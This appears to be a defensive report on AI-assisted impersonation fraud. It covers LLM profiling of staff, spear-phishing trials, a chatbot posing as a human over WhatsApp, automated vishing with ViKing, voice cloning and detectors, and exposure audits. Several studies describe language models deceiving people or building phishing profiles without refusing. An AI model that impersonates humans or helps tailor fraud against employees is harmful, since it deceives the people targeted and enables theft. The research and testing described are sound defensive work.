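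The last test was whether the system could predict how people would rank different approaches. For each of 12 questions about career, communication and interests, participants ranked four options that the system had derived from their profiles. Casoria and Romano scored the match between predicted and actual rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order. The average was 0.36, which means the system put about four of the six pairs of options in the right order, where guessing would get three. It predicted the first choice about 52 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing.

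The predictions were best for communication (0.54) and weaker for career (0.30) and interests (0.23). If that pattern holds more widely, a model is better at judging how to address an employee than at choosing a subject the employee will care about. The right tone is therefore not a reason to trust a message.

Participants ranked four openings, but none of them received a message, took a call or had to decide about a payment, and they might have ignored even the opening they ranked first. There were also few participants, and they worked in security and had public profiles on both sites, so the results may not hold for a typical accounts department. The study also did not test whether the system could pick out, from a whole company, the person who releases payments.

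The cost is the most important finding for defenders. Each profile took about eight and a half minutes and cost between $0.14 and $0.18 in model fees, so a hundred would cost less than $20. Casoria and Romano used OpenAI's commercial models, so OpenAI could in principle have seen the requests.

*From LinkedIn to Tailored Attack in 30 Minutes* describes how researchers at TrendAI, a business unit of the security company Trend Micro, mapped Trend Micro's own leadership as a test. From public LinkedIn data, they arranged the leaders in a hierarchy by job title and had a model interpret each picture together with the post it came from. They searched the web for talks and publications, and guessed email addresses from the company's usual address format. One researcher built the system in just over 24 hours. Profiling the leadership team and preparing tailored phishing material then took less than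 half an hour.

TrendAI did not send the material to anyone, so the test has no success rate. The researchers don't report checking the inferred hierarchy against their employer's real one, though they could have. Trend Micro also sells protection against these attacks, so it benefits from an alarming result. The speed is still believable, given how quickly Casoria and Romano's software worked. *From Holiday Snap to Custom Scam in 30 Minutes*, a companion piece by Huq and Sancho, points out that personal photographs also give attackers clues and are outside a company's security controls.

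### How to carry out an exposure audit

The audit should start from roles, because searching for everything about everyone produces a pile of trivia. The list should include everyone who can:

- enter, approve or release a payment
- change a supplier's bank details or run the payroll
- reset a password or a login method.

Deputies and assistants also belong on the list, as does anyone whose instructions these people would follow. At Fideuram that was the chairman, who probably never entered a payment himself.

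For each role, the auditor looks for the six kinds of fact in the table above. Useful sources include the company's website and filings, job adverts, conference programmes, recordings, and publicity from suppliers and law firms. The auditor should search both logged out and from an ordinary social media account, since the two views differ. The auditor also emails each person on the list to see what their out-of-office reply reveals, and calls the switchboard to find out what reception will tell a stranger. For every fact, the auditor records the source, who controls the page, and whether the fact is stated or inferred.

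Employees should know about the audit and check their own entries, since 29 per cent of participants in the Naples study reported incorrect data in their profiles. The search should cover only facts that would help an impostor, and leave out family matters and anything else unrelated to payments or access. The finished file would be very useful to a fraudster, so few people should have access to it, and the auditor should delete the raw material once the decisions are made.

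The organisation then decides whether to remove each fact, make it vaguer or leave it. Suppose a manufacturer finds that its payments manager's online profile mentions releasing foreign transfers of up to £250,000, that a supplier's website names her as its contact, and that the finance director's out-of-office reply gives his return date and her direct number. The manager can remove the payment limit from her profile, and the director can shorten his reply. Asking the supplier to change its page may not be worth the effort. The company still has to assume that a fraudster knows her name, her job and whom she works for.

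The next step, which organisations most easily skip, is to go through every question staff use to check identity and cross out those the file answers. A help desk that asks for a manager's name and a start date will probably have to drop both questions.

The Home Office's *Controlling Your Exposure* (2020), a guide for British government departments, recommends commissioning an outside assessment at least once a year. A new finance director or an announced acquisition is a good reason to repeat the assessment sooner, because either gives fraudsters a new pretext.

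### Whether removing information is worth the effort

A company has to publish much of this information, so deleting the rest may achieve little. Listed companies must name their directors and announce major deals, and customers and suppliers need someone to contact. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) advises people to limit online recordings of their voice if possible. A payroll clerk can sensibly do this, but a chief executive who speaks to investors every quarter can't. Cloning a voice takes so little recorded speech that deleting nine recordings out of ten would barely hinder an attacker.

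The best evidence for the objection comes from a study at a German university. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, found public information linked to the email addresses of 4,010 of the university's 7,741 staff (51.8 per cent). They sent phishing emails tailored by language models to 3,310 of these people, divided into three groups by the length of the profile the models had produced. The click-through rate was 12.7 per cent for the shortest profiles, 12.1 per cent for the middle group and 6.3 per cent for the longest.

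This doesn't mean that publishing more makes people safer. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles more loosely, which made the emails less specific. The study did not assign public presence at random, so people with long profiles may also have differed in other ways. A professor with a long web page, for example, may be used to odd invitations. The study used fairly small models, and stronger ones may make better use of a long profile.

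The results suggest that a few hundred words about someone are enough to tailor an email to them, since the shortest profiles contained no more than that. Cutting a long profile in half would therefore probably do little to prevent this. Czybik and colleagues consider it infeasible for many institutions, especially universities and public bodies, to remove this information entirely, and advise them to limit unnecessary personal details.

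Removal is more useful for facts that no outsider needs and that appear in only one or two places, such as approval limits, the second approver's name and the direct numbers of payment staff. In 2017, IC3 similarly advised businesses to be careful about posting job duties, hierarchy and out-of-office details. Travel plans are also easy to protect, because executives can post about a trip after coming home. Most of this work takes an afternoon. Web archives may keep deleted pages, so the organisation should treat a published fact as known until it changes.

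Since an organisation can't count on keeping any of these facts secret, its staff should never accept knowledge of an internal fact as proof of identity. A caller who knows the project's code name, the approver's manager and the amount of the last invoice may have got all three from a supplier's mailbox. The same applies to questions like the Ferrari executive's about a book. A wrong answer is a good reason to end the call, but the employee still needs to ring the number on file after a right one.

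## Testing how staff respond to personalised messages

Researchers have measured how often people act on a message that contains correct facts about them, usually by sending test emails and recording the click-through rate, which is the share of recipients who click the link. None of the trials described here asked an employee for a payment, so a finance department also needs its own tests.

### How often people click

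*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared AI with human experts at spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular person. The researchers used flyers and mailing lists to recruit 101 students and other people connected with universities. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work and received a $5 gift card or donation. They expected targeted marketing emails, because the researchers did not mention phishing until afterwards.

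Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. The control group received an ordinary spam email with very little tailoring. Everyone in the human expert group received the same invitation to join a research project, written to appeal to students in any field. For the fully automated group, OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for each person and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email from the resulting profile. For the group with human help, the same software produced the profiles and emails, and a researcher could correct them.

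| Group | People who clicked | Click-through rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human expert | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The counts are derived from the unrounded percentages in the paper. Each Wilson interval gives the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the count.

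The automated emails clearly beat the control email, by 42 percentage points, though allowing for chance the gap could be anywhere from about 20 to 65. The evidence that AI did as well as the experts is much weaker. Those two groups differed by less than half a point, but each had only about 25 people, so the AI could have been anywhere from 28 points worse than the experts to 27 points better.

The setting probably favoured clicks, since the human expert email offered research work to people at universities who had just signed up for a study and were expecting messages. But only 60 of the 101 volunteers were active, meaning they clicked or claimed their gift card within a week. Heiding and colleagues suggest that some of the others never checked their email, which would make the true click rates higher. They may be right, but excluding inactive people would raise the rates almost automatically,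 because anyone who clicked counts as active.

The research tool found accurate and useful information in 88 per cent of cases. In 8 per cent it found the right person but little useful information, and in 4 per cent it described the wrong person. Those shares match 45, 4 and 2 of the 51 people in the two AI groups. The researchers scored the profiles themselves, and knowing each volunteer's affiliation and field made the right person easier to find. The models never refused to do this research.

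Doing the same work by hand took about 34 minutes per person, though the researchers timed it on only four people. With the software, a person spent 2 minutes 41 seconds on checks and corrections, which is 92 per cent less time. The fully automated emails took no human time and cost about four cents each.

Clicking a link is only an early step towards making a payment. To estimate profits, Heiding and colleagues needed the share of clicks that lead to a payment. They found no credible figure, so they used one from online marketing, where a median of 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to a sale or similar result. At that rate, a 54 per cent click-through rate would produce about 13 victims per 1,000 emails. But the marketing figure is based on shoppers, and the assumed payoff of $136 per victim is a poor guide to losses from a company's wire transfers.

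*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested AI-written emails on 684 people at a large university and recorded whether they entered data as well as whether they clicked. Of these, 87 clicked and 35 entered data, so about 60 per cent of the people who clicked went no further. The most effective emails posed as messages from the recipient's supervisor. Of the 241 people sent one, 46 clicked and 20 entered data. A fraudulent transfer takes more steps, because the victim has to enter a new payee and often needs a colleague to release the money.

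*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the 2024 trial. It reports on the same 101 people, so it adds peer review but no new evidence on clicks. Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger independent test at a German university, which also compared ways of writing the emails. Of the 3,310 staff who received emails tailored by AI, 10.0 per cent clicked. A researcher wrote another 100 emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each, and 24 people clicked. About 4 per cent of those who received generic emails clicked.

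Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring by AI nearly tripled the click-through rate. Their comparison favours tailoring a little, because most of the generic emails went to staff about whom the researchers had found no public information, and such people may use email differently. The study also sent generic emails to 600 staff with public information, and about 6 per cent of them clicked. Compared with that group, tailoring raised the click-through rate by somewhat less than a factor of two.

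In Germany, the human writer beat the software by 14 points, and the 2024 trial was too small to rule out a gap of that size. Both studies used models well behind today's best, so the software would probably do better now.

### Which details make a pretext convincing

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested how the amount of workplace detail in a phishing email affects how people respond. They recruited 180 working adults in the United States and told them that they would judge simulated phishing emails written by AI. Each participant gave their job title, some of their responsibilities, a colleague's first name and a project they shared with that colleague. GPT-4o then wrote eight emails per person, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants rated how convincing each email was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email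 or report it.

| Details given to the model | Average rating (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer only | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Employer, name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| The above and job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| The above, a colleague and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the emails that named a colleague and a shared project got clearly more staff to open the link than the emails that named just the employer. The smaller differences for emails with an intermediate level of detail could be chance. A colleague's name and a shared project are usually harder for an attacker to find than a job title, so a company should take more care to keep them private.

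Extra detail also made people less likely to report the email. Among participants who would not open the link, 37 per cent would have reported the employer-only email, compared with 28 per cent for the most detailed one. Fewer people also declined to open the link in the most detailed email, so reports fell from about 25 per cent of all answers to about 16 per cent.

Participants' explanations suggest that personal details made the email convincing when they fitted the person's job. Of 329 comments on these details, 220 gave them as a reason to believe the email and 109 as a reason to doubt it, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. For example, one person was asked for lesson plans but did not write any. The channel raised suspicion more often, with 58 of 62 comments about it giving a reason to doubt the email, such as that the request would normally come through Microsoft Teams. A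 company that always handles payment requests in one system therefore gives its staff an easy way to notice a false request sent another way.

The percentages reflect what participants said they would do, and they are far too high to treat as forecasts. Even the least tailored emails got 32 per cent in the survey, while about 4 per cent of the German staff clicked on a generic email in their real inboxes. The differences between levels of tailoring are more useful, but they probably overstate how much an attacker would gain from it, because participants had typed in the facts themselves. The survey also contained no genuine emails, so it could not show whether people can tell a detailed fake from a detailed real request.

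### A week of conversation

A fraudster who exchanges messages with an employee for days has more chances to win trust than one who sends a single email. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studies romance-baiting, in which criminals build a friendship or romance by text message and then steer the victim into a fake investment. The paper is the source of the 46 and 18 per cent compliance figures that Ashraf cites.

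The experiment had 22 participants, mostly from a university community, after 10 of the original 32 withdrew. The researchers said the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant spent a week exchanging WhatsApp messages with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a language model that used typing delays and small mistakes to pose as a person. Both followed the same general plan, and the conversations stayed platonic.

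On the seventh day, the human and AI partners each asked the participant to install a harmless mobile app. About 10 of the 22 participants installed the AI's app, and 4 installed the human's. The probability of a gap this large arising by chance depends on how many people installed both. It is about 3 in 100 if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and about 18 in 100 if nobody installed both. The apps also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle and the AI a productivity tool.

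The finding on trust is firmer. Participants scored the AI higher than the human partners on a combined trust scale (p = 0.007, so a difference this large would rarely arise by chance), and they sent the AI 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. Some suspected at some point that it was a machine but accepted its excuses. The human partners were university recruits who chatted as part of their jobs, so professional criminals might have done better.

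Installing a free app takes little effort and needs nobody else's approval. A company payment goes through the company's own systems, and a second approver who wasn't part of the conversation has no rapport with the fraudster. The volunteers had also never met their partners and had no other way to reach them. But an employee who gets a message apparently from the chief executive can ring the chief executive to check, and may notice that the tone is wrong.

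The result applies best to frauds that depend on a stranger, such as the false accountant in the Scoular case or the outside lawyers in the New York indictment. A model could make such a stranger seem like a dependable colleague by sending friendly messages for a week, and an employee who has learned to watch for urgency would find little to notice. Fraudsters who pose as a supplier's new accounts manager have the same advantage, because they may exchange emails with staff for months before asking to change the bank details.

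Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from real scam operations, many of them trafficking victims whom gangs had forced to work. All 34 they asked about AI from late 2024 onwards described daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to polish messages, translate and draft replies. None described a fully automated scam. Gangs still used people, partly because forced labour was cheaper than the software, and they left the final request for money to senior staff.

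### What phishing training achieves

Many organisations send employees simulated phishing emails and show a page of advice to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) evaluated this method at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California, with 19,789 employees and eight monthly rounds of emails in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group, who saw only an error message if they clicked.

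Trained staff failed the tests 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. How recently someone had taken the compulsory annual security course made no measurable difference. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8 per cent of recipients fell for an email about an Outlook password, while 30.8 per cent fell for one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56 per cent of employees clicked at least once.

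One likely reason is that few people read the advice. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed only 24 per cent of them. Employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of failing a later test. With static pages, the odds of failing rose by 18.5 per cent for each page an employee completed. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because employees chose whether to finish and only people who kept clicking could complete several pages.

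Most earlier studies concluded that such training helps people recognise phishing, but many of them were done in laboratories or had no untrained group for comparison. Randomised trials in real workplaces have been less encouraging. Ho and colleagues report that in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a trial with 14,733 employees of one company, the training left staff more likely to fall for later tests. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues analysed 17 rounds of test emails to 19,341 university staff. People who had clicked on one test clicked on the next 20.0 per cent of the time, compared with 9.3 per cent for those who had not. Hydari and colleagues attribute 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points of that gap to the click and the advice page, and the rest to lasting differences between people.

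Pages that made an emotional appeal, explained the mental shortcuts that fraudsters exploit, or urged staff to report largely removed the harmful effect. Training alone is therefore weak protection, but an organisation that must provide it can at least use it to show people how to report. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the German study's researchers work, also advises including personalised attacks in training, so that staff know a fraudulent message may contain correct facts about them.

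### Designing a test that ends with a call

None of these trials tested an email followed by a phone call, the method the New York group allegedly used. A company can test this by sending an employee a message in an executive's name, following it with a call, and seeing whether the employee makes an independent check.

Such a test does not need a cloned voice, because the executive can agree to make the call themselves, from a number that staff do not have on file. The real voice is at least as convincing as any clone, so an employee who still rings back would probably do the same after a fraudster's call. The company also avoids making a clone that could leak. Some employees will object afterwards that the request really did come from the boss. The company can avoid this by telling staff in advance that they must ring back before acting on any payment request made by phone.

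The German study is a good model for getting consent from the organisation. The university's security office, administration, elected staff council and data protection officers all approved the exercise. Staff knew that a test was coming but not when. The researchers read every tailored email before sending it and removed four, recorded clicks only in aggregate, and told everyone when the exercise was over. UC San Diego Health assured employees that their results would not affect their jobs. Anonymity is harder in a call test because the caller knows who answered, so the caller should pass on only the result, without the name.

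An executive's name can cause trouble even in a harmless email. The company in *Phishing in Organizations* cancelled a planned test that imitated chief executive fraud because it caused confusion among staff. A call is more intrusive, so a company should start with a handful of people and take some precautions:

- Use only work facts that the exposure audit found, and no story about illness, family, pay or redundancy.
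- Give the bank details of a dummy supplier that the payment system cannot pay.
- Name a coordinator who can stop the test at any moment, and tell the finance director and the bank's fraud team when it will run.
- Have the caller end the call if the employee sounds distressed, and explain the test to everyone involved the same day.
- Get legal advice before recording anything, and get permission before using the name of a real law firm or supplier.

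The coordinator should record more than clicks, because an employee can click on a link and still refuse the payment, or pay without clicking on anything.

| Result | What to record |
|---|---|
| Report | Whether the employee told the security team, and how long it took |
| Completed check | Whether the employee reached the supposed requester on a number already on file before entering a payment |
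| False check | Whether the employee rang a number from the message, or treated the incoming call as confirmation |
| Payment entered | Whether the employee entered the payment without a completed check |
| Second approval | Whether the approver checked independently, only asked the employee, or released the payment |

Hydari and colleagues count an email as safely handled only if the employee reported it and did not click. This standard is useful because an employee who quietly deletes a message leaves colleagues unwarned. Across their 17 rounds, staff clicked on 12.5 per cent of the emails and reported 5.6 per cent. At that reporting rate, if each person decides independently, an email to 30 people has about an 82 per cent chance of being reported at least once, while a targeted message to two people has about an 11 per cent chance. A company that relies on reports to catch mass phishing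 may therefore receive none about a compound impersonation attack on its payments manager.

The San Diego results also show why a company should not judge its progress by comparing one test with the next. If a vacation email in March is followed by a password email in June, clicks will fall even if no one has learned anything. To measure the effect of the call, the company can send everyone the same message, also call a randomly chosen half, and compare completed checks between the two groups.

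Few finance departments have enough staff for a test to measure precisely how often employees complete the check. If 18 of 20 do, the true rate could be from about 70 to 97 per cent. The coordinator will learn more by asking the other two what stopped them. The number on file may have been out of date, for example, or the employee may not have known they were allowed to ring the chief executive.

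## Judging whether a cloned voice can be recognised

In experiments, listeners miss many cloned voices and wrongly suspect many real speakers. But companies often advise staff to listen for a flat tone or odd pauses, and a slightly mechanical voice did make the Ferrari executive suspicious in 2024. Some people also give a caller what it asks for even after recognising that it is a machine.

### How a voice clone works

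A voice-cloning system can copy a person's voice from a short recording because it has already learned how speech sounds from recordings of thousands of other people.

*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes VALL-E, a Microsoft research system that can clone a voice. VALL-E cuts each second of sound into 75 slices and represents each slice by eight codes, so three seconds of speech become 225 slices, or 1,800 codes. The first code in a slice carries broad features such as the speaker's identity, and the other seven add detail. Much as a language model continues a text, VALL-E uses the sample's codes and the sounds of the new text to predict the codes that would follow if the same person went on talking. A decoder then turns those codes into sound.

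Text-to-speech software suits a voicemail, but in a live conversation someone has to compose each reply before the software can speak it. Voice conversion avoids most of that delay because the fraudster talks normally and the software changes only the sound of his voice. He can answer an unexpected question at once, but his phrasing and rhythm remain his own and may seem wrong to someone who knows the real person.

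### Where the "three seconds" claim comes from

The claim that three seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice is older than VALL-E. In the VALL-E paper, Wang and colleagues credit two papers from 2018 with good results from three-second samples, but only for speakers like those in the training data. VALL-E cloned voices that were not in its training data from three-second samples in January 2023, and its paper is probably the main source of the popular claim.

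Wang and colleagues' system needs three seconds of a target's speech to clone the voice, after training on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people. Six native speakers scored, from 1 to 5, how closely each clone resembled the real speaker. Clones of 40 audiobook readers averaged 4.38, against 4.5 for real recordings. For speakers with more varied accents, the clones averaged 3.81 and the real recordings 4.29. Longer samples produced closer matches. On a scale from −1 to 1, speaker-recognition software scored the match at 0.38 for clones made from three seconds of speech and 0.48 for clones made from ten. Real recordings of the same speakers scored 0.55 and 0.62 respectively.

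Strangers found sentences read in a voice cloned by VALL-E close to the original, but nobody tested whether a clone made from three seconds of audio would fool a colleague of the speaker. Some words came out unclear or repeated. VALL-E also reproduced the echo in a sample, so a clone made from a conference talk might sound as if the speaker were still in the hall. Newer systems are better, and *VALL-E 2* (2024) reports speech on a par with human recordings.

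### How well people tell clones from real voices

In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (February 2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues tested whether 22 Americans could tell human voices from AI ones in the opening lines of phishing calls. They wrote four scripts, about a bank, a tax office, a lottery and a game-show prize, with the same "uh" and "um" in every version. Two American men recorded eight clips, and two stock voices from a commercial speech generator were used for another eight. Half the clips were calm and half were urgent. Each participant listened to all 16 and labelled each one as human, AI or uncertain.

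The listeners got 37.5 per cent right, which Bhatti and colleagues describe as worse than guessing. The score was low partly because an "uncertain" answer counted as wrong. Someone who answered "uncertain" a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise would also score 37.5 per cent. A better measure is d′, which compares how often listeners called the synthetic clips AI with how often they called the human clips AI. It was about zero, so the listeners could not tell them apart. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones.

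Listeners treated hesitations and breathing as signs of a person, and smooth or monotonous speech as signs of a machine. Hesitations could not help them because the human and machine clips contained the same ones. The nine of the 22 listeners who had taken part in security awareness programmes got 9.6 clips wrong on average, compared with 10 for the whole group. The study is small, and its stock voices did not imitate specific people.

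*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and is the source of the widely quoted figure that people detect deepfakes 55.5 per cent of the time. An earlier version, *As good as chance*, shows that this figure averages results for images, video, text and audio. Audio alone came to 62.1 per cent, but this was based on only eight results, with an interval from 38 to 83 per cent, so accuracy depends heavily on which fakes the listeners heard. Neither average is a good estimate of how often people would recognise a modern cloned voice on a phone call.

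Studies are more useful when they report results for real and cloned voices separately. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial tool to clone the voices of 220 people and asked 300 listeners whether each clip was real. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, cloned 40 speakers' voices from about four minutes of speech each and ran three tests with 50 listeners each. Only the synthetic voices mixed in with the 40 real recordings changed between tests.

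| Test | Synthetic voices recognised | Real voices recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| Lavan and colleagues, stock AI voices | 59% | 81% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 42% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and stock voices together | 30% of clones, 61% of stock voices | 72% |

Barrington's listeners mistook about one in three real speakers for a machine. In Lavan's tests, people doubted the same real recordings 38 per cent of the time when the other voices were clones, and 19 per cent of the time when they were stock voices. Convincing clones seem to make people less sure of real speakers. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and hesitations from every recording, which may have made all the voices harder to judge.

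An employee on the phone usually wonders who is calling and seldom whether the voice is synthetic. Barrington and colleagues also played pairs of clips to another 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, listeners said yes about 80 per cent of the time. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the typical listener said yes to only 11 per cent of the pairs.

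Longer and less scripted speech is easier to judge. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 56.7 per cent on scripted clips and 76.7 per cent on unscripted ones. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. However, the clones in this test recited transcripts of what the real person had said, whereas a fraudster using voice conversion would be speaking freely, so open-ended questions might help less than these results suggest.

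Training people to spot deepfakes has had mixed results, according to *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025). Concentrating harder may not help much either. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026), a study of 30 people, found that a light mental load did not generally make listeners worse at recognising fake voices, but an urgent payment request puts an employee under much more pressure than that.

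Hardly any of these listeners knew the people they heard. Someone who talks to the chief executive every day would probably do better, as the Ferrari executive did. That advantage disappears when the caller poses as an outside lawyer whom the employee has never met.

### Recognising a machine and still answering it

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes ViKing, an automated calling system that combined speech recognition, a language model and a speech generator to hold whole telephone conversations. The researchers tested it on 240 paid volunteers, who each played a secretary at an invented company and took three calls. Two were harmless, such as a courier asking for the address. In the other, the caller posed as a business partner or colleague and asked for the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password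 or social security number.

The volunteers were split into four groups of 60, each given a stronger warning than the last. The counts for the middle two groups come from the paper's breakdown of failed calls.

| Instructions | Disclosed the information |
|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Also, do not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Also, examples of what to withhold, such as passwords and direct numbers | 23 of 60 (38%) |
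| Also, the company has already suffered attacks by phone | 20 of 60 (33%) |

In all, 124 people (52 per cent) gave the information away. The warnings cut the rate by more than half, a far larger effect than the hospital training in San Diego had on phishing emails. But these volunteers read or watched the warning minutes before the call, and nobody tested whether it would still work a month later.

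After the calls, Figueiredo and colleagues told the volunteers that the callers had been AI. About 82 per cent, or 197 people, said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. But only 116 volunteers had withheld the information, so at least 81 of the 197 had disclosed it. Some may have thought they had recognised the AI only after being told. Companies also use automated callers for ordinary business, so a synthetic voice isn't in itself a reason to refuse a request.

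The volunteers lost nothing by revealing an invented password, so real staff would probably disclose less often. On the other hand, ViKing was a clumsy caller that used stock voices, interrupted people and often paused for a second or two before answering. Of the 116 people who gave nothing away, 48 had offered to transfer the call to a colleague or asked for the request by email, and the system then hung up. These responses protected them without their having to decide whether the caller was genuine.

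Security companies have also tried cloned voices on employees, with the employer's permission. Google's Mandiant described in 2024 a test in which its staff phoned an employee in a colleague's cloned voice. The employee ran a program despite security warnings on the computer. The British company NCC Group reported in 2025 that its testers had converted their own voices during live calls and persuaded staff to take steps such as resetting passwords. Unlike the volunteers in the laboratory studies, these employees were not expecting a test. But both companies sell such exercises. Neither compared the clone with a tester who used an ordinary voice, so nobody can say how much the cloning contributed.

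### Software that analyses the voice

A deepfake detector estimates whether a machine produced a piece of speech. Some detectors look for breathing, the small pop that breath makes on a microphone, sounds that a human vocal tract could not easily make, or slight irregularities in the frequencies. Many are models trained on large collections of real and fake speech, so they may miss fakes from generators whose output was not in the collection.

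Warren, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb*, played clips from three such collections to more than 1,200 people, who classified 73 per cent of them correctly. Detectors wrongly flagged real speech significantly more often than people did on the same material. The collections date from 2021, and both fakes and detectors have improved since, so the results are better evidence of a recurring problem than of current performance.

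A deepfake detector checks whether a voice is synthetic, while speaker verification checks who is speaking by comparing the voice with a stored sample. If an accomplice in the New York case read the lawyer's part in his own voice, a deepfake detector would have correctly classified him as human. It would also correctly flag as synthetic the voice of a customer who has lost the ability to speak and uses a voice generator. Some generators add an inaudible watermark that software can recognise, but a fraudster can choose a generator that doesn't.

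#### How many genuine calls a detector would flag

Accuracy figures from test collections can mislead a company because the collections contain so many fakes, while nearly every call on the company's phone lines is genuine. ASVspoof2021, one of the three collections that Warren and colleagues used, has 589,212 fake clips and 22,617 real ones. A program that labelled every clip fake would be right 96 per cent of the time.

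Suppose, with invented figures, that a company receives 10,000 calls a month and that two of them use a cloned voice. A detector that is 95 per cent accurate on both cloned and genuine calls will flag 1.9 of the two clones on average (0.95 × 2) and about 500 genuine calls (0.05 × 9,998). Only about one flag in 264 is right, and staff who investigate 500 genuine calls a month will soon ignore the flags.

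The company would get far fewer false alarms if it checked only calls that ask for a payment or a change of bank details. If 100 of the 10,000 calls do so, and both clones are among them, the same detector flags on average 1.9 clones and about 5 genuine calls. The table also shows the results if people judged every call by ear, with the accuracy that Barrington and colleagues measured.

| Method | Genuine calls flagged | Clones flagged, of 2 | Share of flags that are right |
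|---|---|---|---|
| Listening to all 10,000 calls | About 3,260 | 1.2 | 0.04% |
| 95% detector on all 10,000 calls | About 500 | 1.9 | 0.4% |
| 95% detector on the 100 payment calls | About 5 | 1.9 | 28% |

Staff who have not been asked to look for fakes would suspect far fewer callers than the first row implies, but they would also miss more clones. A company can make a detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more clones too.

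### Software that follows the conversation

Some software ignores the sound of the voice and analyses what the caller says. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPTMIND*, trained a small language model on 571 Korean phone frauds in which criminals posed as prosecutors. During a call, the model judges whether the caller is a fraudster, explains what the caller wants and predicts what they will say next. It classified 98 per cent of test excerpts correctly, against 90 per cent for a general-purpose ChatGPT model. But every genuine call in the test was from a police officer issuing a summons, so the result doesn't show how often the software would interrupt a real supplier or lawyer.

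The researchers also tested whether warnings change how suspicious people are of a call. They told 98 participants that the caller might be a real prosecutor or a fraudster, then took them through 40 lines of a scripted scam. One group got no warnings, another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and the rest got a prediction at every stage. When the caller asked for financial information, average suspicion was 5.2 without warnings, 6.0 with a single warning and 6.3 with predictions throughout. At the last stage, the averages were 4.4, 5.6 and 5.7.

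The three groups' suspicion ratings did not differ reliably before the request for financial information. Kim and colleagues conclude that predictions at every stage work best, but with about 33 people in each group, the advantage over a single warning is small enough to be chance. One warning at the moment of the request may provide most of the benefit. Participants only rated their suspicion and did not have to decide whether to hang up or pay.

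In *Vishing-Tactics-Bench*, Lee, Sul and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a scam caller would soon ask for information or for money. They first labelled 35,340 lines spoken by scammers in 5,645 calls according to tactics such as building trust or applying pressure. These predictions could help a bank or employer choose its response, for example by blocking password entry when a request for information is likely and blocking payments when a request for money is likely.

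The researchers limited false alarms to 10 per cent of the scam calls that never reached the harm in question. The test had only 40 calls in which the scammer asked first for information and later for money. The best system for these calls gave a warning at least one turn before the demand for money in 75 per cent of them. A language model wrote all the conversations in Chinese. Every one was a fraud, so the study has no false-alarm rate for genuine calls.

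Software of this kind could catch an accomplice who uses his own voice, which a deepfake detector cannot. But a genuine call about a confidential acquisition shares many phrases with a fraudulent one, and neither study tested genuine calls of that kind. The software also has to listen to live conversations, and many employees and customers would object to that.

### What detection can be used for

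Detection is most useful when a mistake does little harm. A security team can run a detector on a suspicious voicemail, with no caller waiting, and use the result to decide how urgently to warn colleagues. If a detector flags a live payment request, the company can hold the payment until someone has checked, and a false alarm loses only a few minutes.

Passing the detector should not be enough for a payment to be released. In the example above, about 93 of the 100 payment calls pass, and the chance that any one of them is a clone is roughly one in 900. That estimate holds only if the attacker can't test his clones in advance. Someone with access to the same detector could try several versions and use one that passes. Human judgement has the same weakness, because a voice that an employee recognises as the boss's could be a good copy.

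A detector's result can be correct and still mislead. Even a perfect detector would have found nothing wrong with the Fideuram chairman's instruction to his finance department, because he gave it himself.

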